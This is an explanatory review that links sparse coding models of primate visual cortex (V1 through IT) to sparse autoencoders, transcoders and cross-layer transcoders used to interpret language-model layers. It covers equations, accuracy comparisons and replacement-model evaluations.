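Olshausen and Field ended their 1996 paper by naming the highly nonlinear neurons at later stages as a remaining challenge. Stacking a second dictionary on top of the first does not help. If the second dictionary describes the first one's coefficients as $a = \sum_k c_k \psi_k$, the image is still a weighted sum of fixed patterns, with coefficients $c_k$. The two dictionaries are equivalent to a single dictionary, just as a chain of linear filters is equivalent to a single filter, so a deeper model needs a nonlinearity between its stages.

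*A multi-layer sparse coding network learns contour coding from natural images* (Hoyer and Hyvärinen, 2002) applied sparse coding to the outputs of model complex cells. This second stage learned units that respond to longer contours.

*Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, 2008) describes a model that learned both stages from natural images. The first stage learned edges, and the second learned combinations of edges, including long contours, corners and junctions. The researchers compared the second stage with macaque V2 neurons that experimenters had tested with angles of different widths and orientations. As a population, the model units had preferences similar to those of the neurons.

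*A Hierarchical Statistical Model of Natural Images Explains Tuning Properties in V2* (Hosoya and Hyvärinen, 2015) used a fixed model of V1 and learned only the stage after it. The units in that stage matched three sets of findings from macaque V2. Some combined similar angles across their receptive field, and others combined different angles. Many preferred a particular corner but were more sensitive to one of its two sides. Some also responded less when a bar became too long or too wide. Matching all three with one model is a stronger result than matching any one of them, because it is harder.

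Both studies compared populations of model units with populations of neurons. Neither predicted the responses of individual V2 neurons to new natural images, a test on which V1 models did poorly. The comparisons also relied on simple artificial shapes.

### Sparseness along the visual pathway

If each area recoded its input more sparsely, sparseness should increase from V1 onwards. Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011), in *Sparse Coding in Striate and Extrastriate Visual Cortex*, measured lifetime sparseness in V1, V2 and V4 of macaques viewing natural images and found no such increase. Rust and DiCarlo (2012), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness along the Ventral Visual Stream*, found closely matched sparseness in V4 and IT. An average neuron in either area gave more than half of its maximum response to about 10% of natural images.

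IT neurons prefer much more complicated shapes than V4 neurons do, which alone would make them respond to fewer images. Rust and DiCarlo's explanation for the equal sparseness is that IT neurons also tolerate more change in position and size. Suppose a neuron responds to 10% of images. If it also required a second feature that is present in a tenth of those images, it would respond to 1%. If it then accepted the pair at any of ten positions, it would respond to about 10% again, so its sparseness would be the same even though its preferences had changed a great deal.

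These results don't rule out a limit on activity in every area. Willmore and colleagues found that responses were roughly exponentially distributed, and an exponential distribution carries the most information for a given average firing rate. Neurons might therefore be carrying as much information as a fixed energy budget allows. But a limit that applies equally to every area cannot explain why V4 neurons prefer curves while IT neurons prefer faces.

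The other half of the objective, reconstruction, fits the later areas even less well. Rebuilding an image from its code requires the code to contain the position and size of everything in the image, but the responses of IT neurons depend little on either. Sparse coding is thus a more plausible account of V1 than of later areas, where some other goal would have to determine which information to keep.

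### Predicting the future instead of the present

One candidate for such a goal is temporal prediction, the idea that neurons represent the parts of their input that help predict what comes next. The most direct comparison between this goal and encoding the present comes from work on the retina. In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026) trained a network of spiking units on films of natural scenes. One version had to reconstruct the current frame from its recent spikes, and another had to predict the frame 128 milliseconds later. The two versions were otherwise identical, and both were penalized for the energy their connections used.

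The predictive network's units fell into four groups that resembled the ON and OFF types of midget and parasol cells. The other network had no parasol-like units. Unlike the predictive network, it also failed to reproduce how some ganglion cells respond when an expected stimulus does not appear. Taylor and colleagues compared both networks with recordings from several species, including macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders, and found that the predictive network better predicted ganglion cells' responses to natural images and films.

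This is a good comparison because both networks have the same architecture, and it tests predictions of real responses as well as the shapes of filters. However, Taylor and colleagues chose the 128-millisecond delay partly because it worked well across species, which gave the predictive network some help. The result is also not direct evidence about V1 or IT.

Without the energy penalty, the predictive network's receptive fields became broad and indistinct. So temporal prediction is an alternative to the reconstruction term in Olshausen and Field's objective more than to the idea that neural activity should use little energy.

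### Describing the input and identifying the code

Olshausen and Field's photographs were grids of pixels, and nothing in the camera represented edges, but edge-shaped elements described the photographs sparsely. The dictionary of these elements captured a regularity in the scenes, and it would have been the same if no animal had evolved a visual cortex.

Researchers need evidence from the brain itself to tell whether it uses such a code. They can change the input and see whether the receptive fields change as predicted, or disrupt the competition between neurons and see whether the code becomes less sparse. So far, the first kind of test has supported sparse coding more than the second.

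A sparse autoencoder is a step closer to the language model than Olshausen and Field's dictionary was to the brain, because it learns from the model's own activations rather than from text. But it has the same limitation, since a few active features may describe an activation vector very well even if later layers respond to different combinations of its numbers.

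## Models of neurons beyond primary visual cortex

A model with two convolutional layers predicts V1 neurons' responses to still images about as well as any deeper model. For the areas after V1, researchers began with models no deeper than that, fitted directly from the image, and most of the predictions were poor. Predictions improved a great deal when the fitted part of the model received something closer to the neuron's real input, such as the output of a simulated V1 or the features of a network trained to recognize objects.

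### V2 and V4 neurons fitted from images

Willmore, Prenger and Gallant (2010) used natural images to estimate the tuning of a large sample of V2 neurons and compared it with tuning in V1. About half of the V2 neurons looked much like V1 neurons. The rest preferred more complex features, and differed from V1 neurons mainly in that certain patterns in the image suppressed their responses more strongly. Rowekamp and Sharpee (2017), in *Cross-orientation suppression in visual area V2*, found that edges that excited a V2 neuron tended to have suppressive edges nearby, at right angles to them, and that this arrangement recurred across the receptive field.

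If many V2 neurons resemble V1 neurons, a model of V1 should predict some of their responses. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* reports that a model built only from the pooled outputs of oriented filters explained nearly 30% of the variance across 103 V2 neurons.

V4 was harder. David, Hayden and Gallant (2006), in *Spectral receptive field properties explain shape selectivity in area V4*, used much the same energy model as David and Gallant had in V1, a weighted sum of the contrast at each angle and stripe width:

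$$r = \sum_s w_s P_s$$

Here $P_s$ is the energy in band *s*, a particular combination of angle and stripe width. The model ignores where the stripes are, so shifting a shape does not change its prediction. This suits V4, where neurons tolerate some change in position. The fitted weights were often high for two angles, and the model correctly predicted that many V4 neurons prefer patterns such as concentric rings to straight gratings. David and colleagues took their results as evidence that a model of this kind is enough to describe the general mechanisms behind shape selectivity in V4. But the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was only 0.32, so the model explained roughly a tenth of the variance.

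Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair (2014), in *Spectral receptive fields do not explain tuning for boundary curvature in V4*, found a way to test the model without fitting it. Any image is a sum of striped patterns. Rotating the image by 180 degrees moves the stripes of each pattern but doesn't change their angle, width or contrast. Every $P_s$ therefore stays the same, so the model must predict the same response to a teardrop pointing up and a teardrop pointing down.

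They checked this in 109 V4 neurons that had viewed 366 simple shapes. If the model were right, a neuron should respond much more similarly to a shape and its 180-degree rotation than to other pairs of rotations of that shape. For 68 of the neurons, responses were about equally similar in both cases. A few neurons behaved as the model predicts, while others tended to respond weakly to the 180-degree rotation of any shape they responded to strongly.

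The same neurons' responses were easier to predict from the shape's outline. Pasupathy and Connor had proposed in 2001 that a V4 neuron prefers a certain curvature at a certain position around the object, for example a sharp point at the upper right. Their model divides a shape's outline into four to eight segments, scores each by how closely it matches the neuron's preference, and takes the highest score. In their original work, a version with nine parameters reached an average correlation of 0.57. Oleskiw and colleagues found that the curvature model predicted responses to held-out shapes better than the spectral model for 77 of the 109 neurons, although the spectral model had 153 weights. Most of the neurons that the spectral model predicted best simply preferred an overall orientation.

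The curvature model, though, needs an outline that someone has already traced. It works on isolated shapes and doesn't explain how a brain would get from an image to a list of curved segments. Cadieu and colleagues (2007) partly explained this step with a model that combines oriented segments into curves and gains tolerance to position in small steps, by taking the largest response over nearby locations. On the same recordings, it explained about as much variance as the nine-parameter curvature model. Curvature therefore doesn't need to be an input, since a few nonlinear steps on top of V1-like filters can produce it.

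### Curved contours in natural films

Testing a handful of shapes leaves open whether V4 neurons prefer curves in ordinary scenes. Sharpee, Kouh and Reynolds (2013), in *Trade-off between curvature tuning and position invariance in visual area V4*, showed each V4 neuron about 30,000 frames of natural film and fitted a model that can be written roughly as

$$r = \max_p\; g(w_1 \cdot x_p,\; w_2 \cdot x_p)$$

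where $x_p$ is the part of the image around position *p*. The model looks for the same two patterns, $w_1$ and $w_2$, at every position within some range, combines the two matches with a fitted curve *g*, and responds if the combination turns up anywhere. The fit determines the patterns, the curve and the size of the range.

Using the same patterns at every position greatly reduces the amount of data required. *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* (Sharpee, 2016) estimates that a model that didn't reuse patterns across positions would need about 50 to 100 separate patterns to do the same job.

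Many of the fitted patterns were curved contours, although nobody had chosen the films for their curves and the same films had given straight contours in V1. Neurons that preferred tighter curves tolerated less change in position. Sharpee and colleagues concluded that these neurons collect strong input from a narrower region. A high spiking threshold could also make a neuron respond over a smaller area, because the neuron would need a near-perfect match, but it should also make the neuron fire more sparsely, and these neurons did not.

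The two patterns also tended to be offset versions of each other, like the two filters of a V1 complex cell but along a curve. Sharpee suggests a simple way to build such a neuron by adding up complex cells with different preferred angles to get a curve, then adding up copies of that curve at different positions.

On held-out film, the model captured 59% of the information that spikes carried about the stimulus, with individual neurons ranging from 25% to 99.8%. Explained variance gave similar results. Noise carries no information about the stimulus, so these figures can be compared with shares of explainable variance, and they are much higher than the spectral model's. Sharpee and colleagues note that LN models of V1 had done no better on the same films by the same measure, so V4 seemed no harder to predict than V1 once the model included the right kind of tolerance to position.

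### Why one filter cannot make a face cell

Pitkow and Meister, in *Neural Computation in Sensory Systems*, give a geometric argument for why one filter applied to the image cannot describe neurons such as the face cells of IT. A human eye has about six million cones, so we can treat an image on the retina as a point in a space with six million dimensions. If a face turns slowly from left to right, the point moves along a curved path. If the face also tilts, moves closer or passes into shadow, the paths together form a large and very crumpled surface. A cell that responds to that face in all these conditions must respond only to points on this surface.

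An LN neuron responds in a much simpler region. Its response changes only along the direction of its filter, so the boundary between images that drive it and images that don't is flat, whatever curve follows the filter. At best, this flat boundary touches the crumpled surface at one point and matches its slope there. Pitkow and Meister conclude that an LN neuron's receptive field is geometrically no more complicated than a single photoreceptor's, and that measuring it does little to explain how a face cell comes about.

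The fitted filters look suspiciously alike from one stage to the next. Those of the retina's bipolar cells are almost the same as those of neurons in the thalamus, even though the retina alone has about 70 types of neuron. Measuring a filter with flickering noise may hide most of what these circuits do.

What can account for a face cell is a short series of simple nonlinear steps. Pitkow and Meister show how with only two receptors, so that every stimulus is a point on a flat sheet, and a target neuron that should respond only inside a thin, winding strip:

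1. For each receptor, create several neurons that each respond to a small range of its values.
2. Combine one neuron from each receptor with a logical AND. Each combination responds only in one small square of the sheet.
3. Combine all the squares that lie along the strip with a logical OR.

With 10 ranges for each of two receptors, the middle step needs 100 neurons. With six receptors it would need a million, and with six million cones the scheme is unworkable. Pitkow and Meister acknowledge that one layer of nonlinear units can in principle compute any function, but it may need an enormous number of units whose contributions have to cancel very precisely. Several smaller expansions in a row need far fewer neurons.

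In the same example, the last neuron has an extremely complicated relationship to the receptors, but it only computes a logical OR of its inputs, which is a sum followed by a threshold. If an experimenter could record the neurons of the middle step, an LN model with those recordings as input would describe the last neuron exactly. The middle neurons compute ANDs, which are also sums followed by thresholds, so an LN model could describe them exactly from their own inputs. The failure of a filter fitted from pixels is therefore very weak evidence about how complicated a neuron's own contribution is.

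### Fitting a stage from the stage before it

The middle temporal area (MT) provides the clearest demonstration in real neurons. MT neurons respond to motion, and the area lies on a different branch of the visual system from V4 and IT. Many of its inputs come directly from V1. According to Sharpee, the V1 cells that project to MT are mostly complex cells, and MT receptive fields are about ten times as large as theirs.

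Experimenters test MT with plaids, which consist of two gratings drifting in different directions. People usually see a plaid as a single pattern moving in a third direction. V1 cells respond to the separate gratings, while many MT cells respond to the motion of the whole pattern.

Rust, Mante and colleagues (2006), in *How MT Cells Analyze the Motion of Visual Patterns*, modelled an MT neuron as an LN unit whose input is a population of simulated V1 cells:

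$$r = f\Big(\sum_\theta w_\theta\, v_\theta\Big)$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the response of V1 cells that prefer direction $\theta$, divided by the activity of other V1 cells. The weights $w_\theta$ can be positive or negative.

A small example shows why this can work. Leave out the division and suppose that each V1 cell responds only to its preferred direction. Let the MT neuron's weights be $w_\theta = \cos\theta$, so that it adds up inputs from a wide range of directions around 0 degrees and subtracts inputs from the opposite ones. A plaid moving in direction $\phi$ contains gratings moving at $\phi - 60°$ and $\phi + 60°$. The weighted sum is

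$$\cos(\phi - 60°) + \cos(\phi + 60°) = \cos\phi$$

which is largest when the whole pattern moves at 0 degrees, although neither grating moves in that direction. A neuron that had a positive weight only at 0 degrees would respond instead when one of the two gratings moved at 0 degrees, that is, when the pattern moved at 60 degrees to either side.

Rust and colleagues fitted their model to recordings of individual MT neurons, and it predicted those neurons' responses to gratings and plaids, which were measured separately. It also covered the whole range of MT cells, from those that follow the gratings to those that follow the pattern. The pattern cells had the broad positive weights and strong opposing suppression of the example, and a particular form of division in the V1 stage. The V1 stage must be nonlinear, because two linear steps would amount to a single filter.

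This is strong evidence that one LN step can produce a property that looks complicated. But the tests used gratings, which are easy stimuli, and the V1 cells were simulated. If the simulation is inaccurate, the fitted weights may compensate for its errors and no longer describe the real connections.

*Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* comes closer to using the real inputs. It models V2 cells as weighted sums of responses from V1 inputs and tests them on 97 families of textures. Real V2 neurons respond more strongly to natural textures than to noise with the same mix of angles and stripe widths, and V1 neurons mostly do not. The model cells show the same preference without a further nonlinear stage. Their preference is stronger than the one measured in real V2 cells in an earlier experiment with 15 families, so the match is only qualitative.

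In *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) built a hierarchy that imitates V1 and V2 and learned only its last layer from V4 recordings. They found that V4 neurons combine several parts of a shape from across the receptive field, with about as much inhibition as excitation. The earlier curvature model, in which each neuron prefers a single piece of outline, was probably too simple.

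### Reading V4 and IT from a trained network

Nobody has a good formula for the neurons that feed inferior temporal cortex (IT), so researchers could not fit IT neurons from the stage before them. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) instead predicted each neuron's response with a weighted sum of features from a deep convolutional network trained to categorize objects. Only the weights in that sum were fit to neural recordings.

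The network's last layer predicted about half of the explainable variance in IT, and the layer before it predicted about half in V4. Earlier models had explained far less. Networks that were better at categorizing objects tended to predict IT better, which suggests that categorizing objects well requires a network to compute some of the same things as IT.

In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, another comparison from 2014, the trained networks represented objects much better than a V1-like baseline that described each image with 86,400 numbers and a V2-like one that used 24,316. A large number of features is therefore not enough to represent objects well.

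Abbasi-Asl, Chen and colleagues (2018) used the same approach on a harder test in *The DeepTune framework for modeling and characterizing neurons in visual cortex*. Yamins and colleagues had shown computer-generated objects pasted onto backgrounds, while this study measured the responses of 71 V4 neurons to a sequence of ordinary photographs, each shown for a fraction of a second. Predictions from a weighted sum of V1-like filter outputs had an average correlation of 0.33 with the neurons' responses. Features from the first layer of AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, did about as well. The second layer reached 0.44 and the fifth 0.46.

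Most of the improvement came from one extra nonlinear layer, much as in V1, and later layers added little. The second-layer model explained 30.3% of the explainable variance, which is well above the spectral model's result in V4 but still less than a third.

### Face cells in a space of faces

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, found that a much smaller set of features was enough to model face cells. They described each of 2,000 faces with 50 numbers. Half the numbers described the face's shape, based on the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, and half described its appearance after the landmarks had been moved to standard positions. They then recorded 205 cells in face-selective regions of the macaque's IT cortex.

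The response of a typical cell was close to a weighted sum of these numbers. It rose steadily as faces changed along one direction in the 50-dimensional space. Changes at right angles to that direction barely affected the cell, even when they produced faces that looked like different people. An LN neuron with these numbers as its inputs would behave this way, although Pitkow and Meister's argument rules out an LN model of a face cell that takes the cones as its inputs.

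The two results do not conflict, because contour lines can be straight in one set of coordinates and curved in another. Suppose a neuron's response depends only on how far a stimulus $(x_1, x_2)$ lies from the origin. Its contour lines are circles when plotted against $x_1$ and $x_2$, so no single filter can describe it. The same contour lines are straight when plotted against distance and angle, because the response does not change with angle.

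Finding a space in which a neuron is linear means little by itself, because every neuron is linear in some set of coordinates, such as one that includes its own response. The finding is meaningful only if the researchers fixed the space without looking at that neuron, and it means more if the space is small and works for many neurons. Chang and Tsao's space does well on all of these counts, because it came from photographs of faces and has only 50 dimensions. The AlexNet features are much less convincing because there are so many of them. AlexNet's second layer has 43,264 features, and Abbasi-Asl and colleagues used nine time lags, so each neuron had 389,376 weights and at most 24,000 measurements to fit them with. A penalty on large weights and a held-out test guard against overfitting, but a linear fit with that many weights is not a simple description of a neuron.

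Curvature is another candidate for a natural set of coordinates. Connor, Brincat and Pasupathy (2007) review evidence that neurons encode it from V2 through V4 and into several stages of IT.

Chang and Tsao's result is also narrower than people sometimes assume. All the stimuli were faces, so the weighted sum does not explain why a face cell responds to a face but not to a chair. The landmarks were supplied with the faces, so the result does not explain how the brain finds them in an image. The difficult nonlinear processing happens somewhere before the weighted sum, and the model uses the face space in place of it.

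### Many networks predict about equally well

A weighted sum of network features can predict a neuron's responses even if the network and the brain compute those features differently. The best reason to suspect this is that many different networks succeed. Abbasi-Asl and colleagues fitted 18 models to each V4 neuron, using three networks, three layers of each and two regression methods. All 18 had average correlations above 0.42. The networks have different designs, so they cannot all share the brain's sequence of steps.

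*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) describes a similar result in human IT, measured with brain scans. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, so learned features matter. But adjusting the weight of each feature to fit the brain data improved the match by 124%, so much of the agreement between a network and IT comes from the fitting step.

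A model with a good average score can also fail on particular neurons. In the V2 recordings described above, the simple V1 model beat most of the deep networks on the quarter of neurons that the V1 model predicted best. Those networks are far more powerful than the V1 model, which is a set of oriented filters, but they had lost or distorted something that V2 neurons keep.

One response is to trust only what the competing models agree on. Abbasi-Asl and colleagues started from random noise and gradually changed it to increase a model's predicted response, with penalties that kept the image smooth. They did this for all 18 models of a neuron and looked for recurring patterns. For one neuron, the images consistently showed edges meeting at about a right angle. Such agreement makes a claim about what the neuron prefers more credible, but it gives no information about the steps that produce the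 preference, because the models differ on those steps.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, tested such images in monkeys. They used a network-based model of V4 to design images that should drive a chosen recording site as strongly as possible. Many sites responded more strongly to these images than to any of the natural ones. They also tried to drive one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded. Controlling responses in this way is a much harder test of a model than predicting responses to held-out photographs, because the optimization tends to produce unusual images on which a slightly wrong model is likely to fail badly.

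In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a V4 model needs to be so large. They trained an ensemble of deep networks directly on V4 recordings, and it predicted responses about 50% more accurately than networks trained on object recognition. They then compressed the ensemble into small models of individual neurons, which had 5,000 times fewer parameters and were about as accurate. They used the small models to design images, including some with slight changes meant to alter the response sharply, and real neurons responded as predicted.

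The small models resemble the minimodels of V1. Their early filters are similar from neuron to neuron, but each model combines the filters' outputs differently. One model detected dots and was small enough for the researchers to work out how. Most of the large networks' complexity was evidently not needed to describe these neurons, so a deep network can be hard to understand even when the neuron it predicts is less complicated.

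Neither experiment identifies the mechanism that produces a neuron's response. Designed images can rule out models that agree on photographs, but they can't distinguish between models that predict the same response to every image and compute it in different steps.

### How far accuracy falls with depth

Rowekamp and Sharpee (2025), in *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages*, fitted the same type of two-layer model to macaque areas V1, V2 and V4. Each unit in the model can respond to products of pairs of inputs as well as to a weighted sum. An earlier version that allowed these products only in the first layer had worked for V2 but not for V4. Even with products in both layers, the newer model's score fell from 0.59 in V1 to 0.34 in V2 and 0.26 in V4.

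The table lists this result with the others. Values are safer to compare along a row than down a column, because the rows use different measures.

| Model | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of contrast energy, natural stimuli | 40% | | 10% | |
| Two layers with products (Rowekamp and Sharpee) | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.26 | |
| Decision trees (Rowekamp and Sharpee) | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.26 | |
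| Two patterns at any position (Sharpee and colleagues) | | | 59% | |
| Readout from trained networks, mostly photographs | 50% | | 30% | |
| Readout from a trained network, objects on backgrounds | | | about 50% | about 50% |

Accuracy falls from V1 to V4 in every row that covers both, by a factor of about 1.7 to 4. The largest drop, in the first row, is also the least reliable, because the two figures may not be on the same scale. The V1 figure is an extrapolation to unlimited data, while the V4 figure is roughly the square of the average correlation of 0.32 from David and colleagues. Accuracy falls least for the readouts from trained networks, but those two figures come from different laboratories that used different images.

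The decision trees assume very little about the form of a neuron's response, yet they did no better in V4 than the two-layer model, so the drop is not due to something peculiar to that model. V4 responses may be harder to learn from images with limited data, whatever the method. The drop could also come from differences in how the stimuli changed over time across the experiments, which may have made some neurons easier to predict than others.

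Sharpee and colleagues' finding that V4 is no harder to model than V1 seems to contradict this. The species may be part of the explanation. Their V1 recordings came from cats, and Rowekamp and Sharpee's model also did worse in cat V1, at 0.45, than in macaque V1, so V4 would compare better with V1 in cats than in macaques. Sharpee and colleagues also designed their model to handle tolerance to position, which matters more in V4, so it avoided one of the main reasons simpler models fail there.

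The evidence supports a real decline from V1 to V4 in the scores of shallow models that start from the image, probably to half the V1 score or less. There is no good evidence that the decline continues at the same rate into IT. Yamins and colleagues predicted IT about as well as V4 by using later features for IT than for V4.

None of these numbers measures how hard it is to predict a V4 neuron from its own inputs, which would be the fairer comparison for a transcoder that covers one layer.

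## Sparse surrogates for the layers of a language model

Researchers use sparse surrogates instead of a network's own neurons mainly because of superposition, the hypothesis that the network spreads each concept over many neurons.

### More concepts than neurons

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the standard model, in which an activation vector is a sum of directions:

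$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how strongly concept *i* is present and $w_i$ is its direction. A vector of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If the network stores more concepts than that, some directions overlap, and reading one concept also picks up others, an effect researchers call interference.

Interference does little harm if concepts are rare. Suppose a network must store two concepts, $f_1$ and $f_2$, in a single number. Each is 1 on a random 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. The network can store $h = f_1 - f_2$. Setting negative values of $h$ to zero then recovers $f_1$ on every token except those where both concepts are present, about one in 10,000. This readout misses about 1% of the variance in $f_1$. Without the threshold, even the best linear readout misses half of it, because $h$ varies as much with $f_2$ as with $f_1$.

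Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even if a network represents all its concepts as directions at right angles. For example, the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. A researcher could separate the concepts by rotating the axes, without a dictionary of millions of entries.

### From the autoencoder to the cross-layer transcoder

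A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the concepts in an activation vector *h* without any information about what they are:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\, z + b_{\text{out}}$$

Each row of the encoder $W_{\text{in}}$ is the direction one feature reads. The threshold function $\sigma$ sets most features to zero. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction one feature writes, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. The basic version minimizes

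$$\| h - \hat h \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

averaged over many tokens. This is Olshausen and Field's cost with one of their simpler penalties.

Computing the coefficients in one pass, without Olshausen and Field's search, requires longer vectors, at least in theory. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to recover every combination of active concepts, the vector's length must grow almost with the square of the number of active concepts. A search for the sparsest explanation needs a length only roughly proportional to that number. With 100 active concepts out of 10 million, and ignoring constant factors, the linear map needs about 10,000 numbers and the search about 1,150. The threshold in an SAE's encoder helps to suppress interference, but it does not make features compete as the search does.

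The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the values of features that it has correctly detected. If a feature should have the value 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the loss is lowest at 0.9. Two newer threshold functions avoid this. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. For inputs of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.2 gives 0.9, 0.3 and 0, while TopK with *k* = 1 gives 0.9, 0 and 0.

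An SAE describes a vector but not the computation that produced it. A per-layer transcoder addresses this by using the same formula with a different target. If $x_\ell$ is the input to the MLP in layer $\ell$ and $y_\ell$ is its output, then

$$z_\ell = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

and training minimizes $\| y_\ell - \hat y_\ell \|^2$ plus the same kind of penalty.

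A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) keeps the encoders and adds decoders. The features of layer *k* get a separate decoder for every layer from *k* onwards, and the reconstruction of each MLP adds up everything written to it. With the constant terms left out,

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together by minimizing

$$\sum_\ell \| y_\ell - \hat y_\ell \|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \| w_{\ell,i} \|\, z_{\ell,i}\big)$$

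where $w_{\ell,i}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature *i* in layer $\ell$ joined end to end, and *c* is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about $\lambda$ however strong it is. It also costs about $\lambda$ however many layers it writes to. Three features that each serve one layer cost three times as much as one feature that serves all three, so the penalty favours features that span layers.

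A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can give much shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1.

If we set every decoder that crosses layers to zero, a CLT becomes a set of per-layer transcoders, as *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) notes. The extra decoders take a lot of compute, since a model with 36 layers needs 666 decoders instead of 36. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on a high-end processor. Academic groups can now train smaller ones. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues trained one with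 about a million features on the open model Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight processors.

### Scoring a surrogate

For a surrogate, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{mean of } \| y - \hat y \|^2}{\text{mean of } \| y - \bar y \|^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average output. A perfect surrogate scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1. Draye and colleagues report explained variances of about 0.7 to 0.8 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, which correspond to an FVU of 0.2 to 0.3.

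Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, prefer the FVU to the raw squared error because activations differ in size from layer to layer, and training on raw error would favour the layers with the largest activations. If one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's, missing 1% of the variance in the first adds as much raw error as missing all of it in the second. Draye and colleagues address the problem by rescaling the activations before they train a CLT.

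The other standard measure is L0, the average number of features active on a token. TopK fixes it at *k*, while the other thresholds let it vary. A surrogate can usually reduce its error by activating more features, but this makes the explanation longer, so error and L0 need to be read together.

### Replacing every MLP at once

Surrogates that each have a low error may still fail when used together. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model, which replaces every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction and runs the attention blocks as usual. After the first replacement, the residual stream is slightly wrong, so the next layer's features receive an input that differs from those they were trained on, and the errors can build up.

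The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its error was 21.7%. The larger model was therefore harder to fit even with three times as many features. It is difficult to say by how much, because the two CLTs also differed in their training data and sparsity penalties.

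The 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time on short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes tokens that almost any replacement would get right, such as the end of a stock phrase.

Agreement of 50% is less bad than it sounds, because the CLT replaces 17 MLPs (the first layer has none). If each replacement independently preserved the answer 96% of the time, all 17 together would preserve it half the time. The errors are surely not independent, but the calculation shows how demanding the test is. Barez and colleagues add that a softer measure, such as the difference between the two models' probabilities, might give a different result, and that nobody has adequately tested these surrogates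 on text unlike their training data.

Errors also compound in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports that both kinds of transcoder stayed close to the original model when they replaced only its last layers, but did worse when they replaced all its layers for every part of the image.

### A replacement for one prompt

To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues use a more exact version, the local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt:

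1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales its vectors.
2. Substitute the CLT for the MLPs, holding the recorded patterns and factors fixed.
3. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the CLT's reconstruction.

The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt by construction, because the error terms correct whatever the CLT gets wrong. An untrained CLT would match exactly too, so the match is no evidence that the CLT is good.

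The benefit is that everything between one feature and the next is now linear. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and each earlier feature contributes its activity multiplied by a fixed weight. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as a network, called an attribution graph, and remove the weak ones so a person can read it.

The graph can't be traced back past an error term, because nothing explains where the term came from. In one test, the model refused a malware request whose spelling and capitals were scrambled. The graph showed nearly all error terms at the scrambled words, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had set off the refusal. Error terms also stay fixed if a researcher changes an earlier feature, whereas the true errors would change.

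### Features that match single neurons

Ameisen and colleagues also tested a surrogate that takes less compute. It keeps the MLP's own neurons and sets weakly active ones to zero, but it did much worse than either kind of transcoder. This seemed to confirm that neurons are the wrong units.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a small change closes much of the gap. They kept only the most active neurons on each token and multiplied the MLP output by one trained matrix. On Gemma 3 4B, another open model from Google, this surrogate changed the model's next-token probabilities less than transcoders did, although its FVU was substantially higher. Some of the variance that transcoders capture therefore seems to have little effect on the model's output. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because they trained the matrix partly to preserve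 those probabilities, while transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct the MLP's output.

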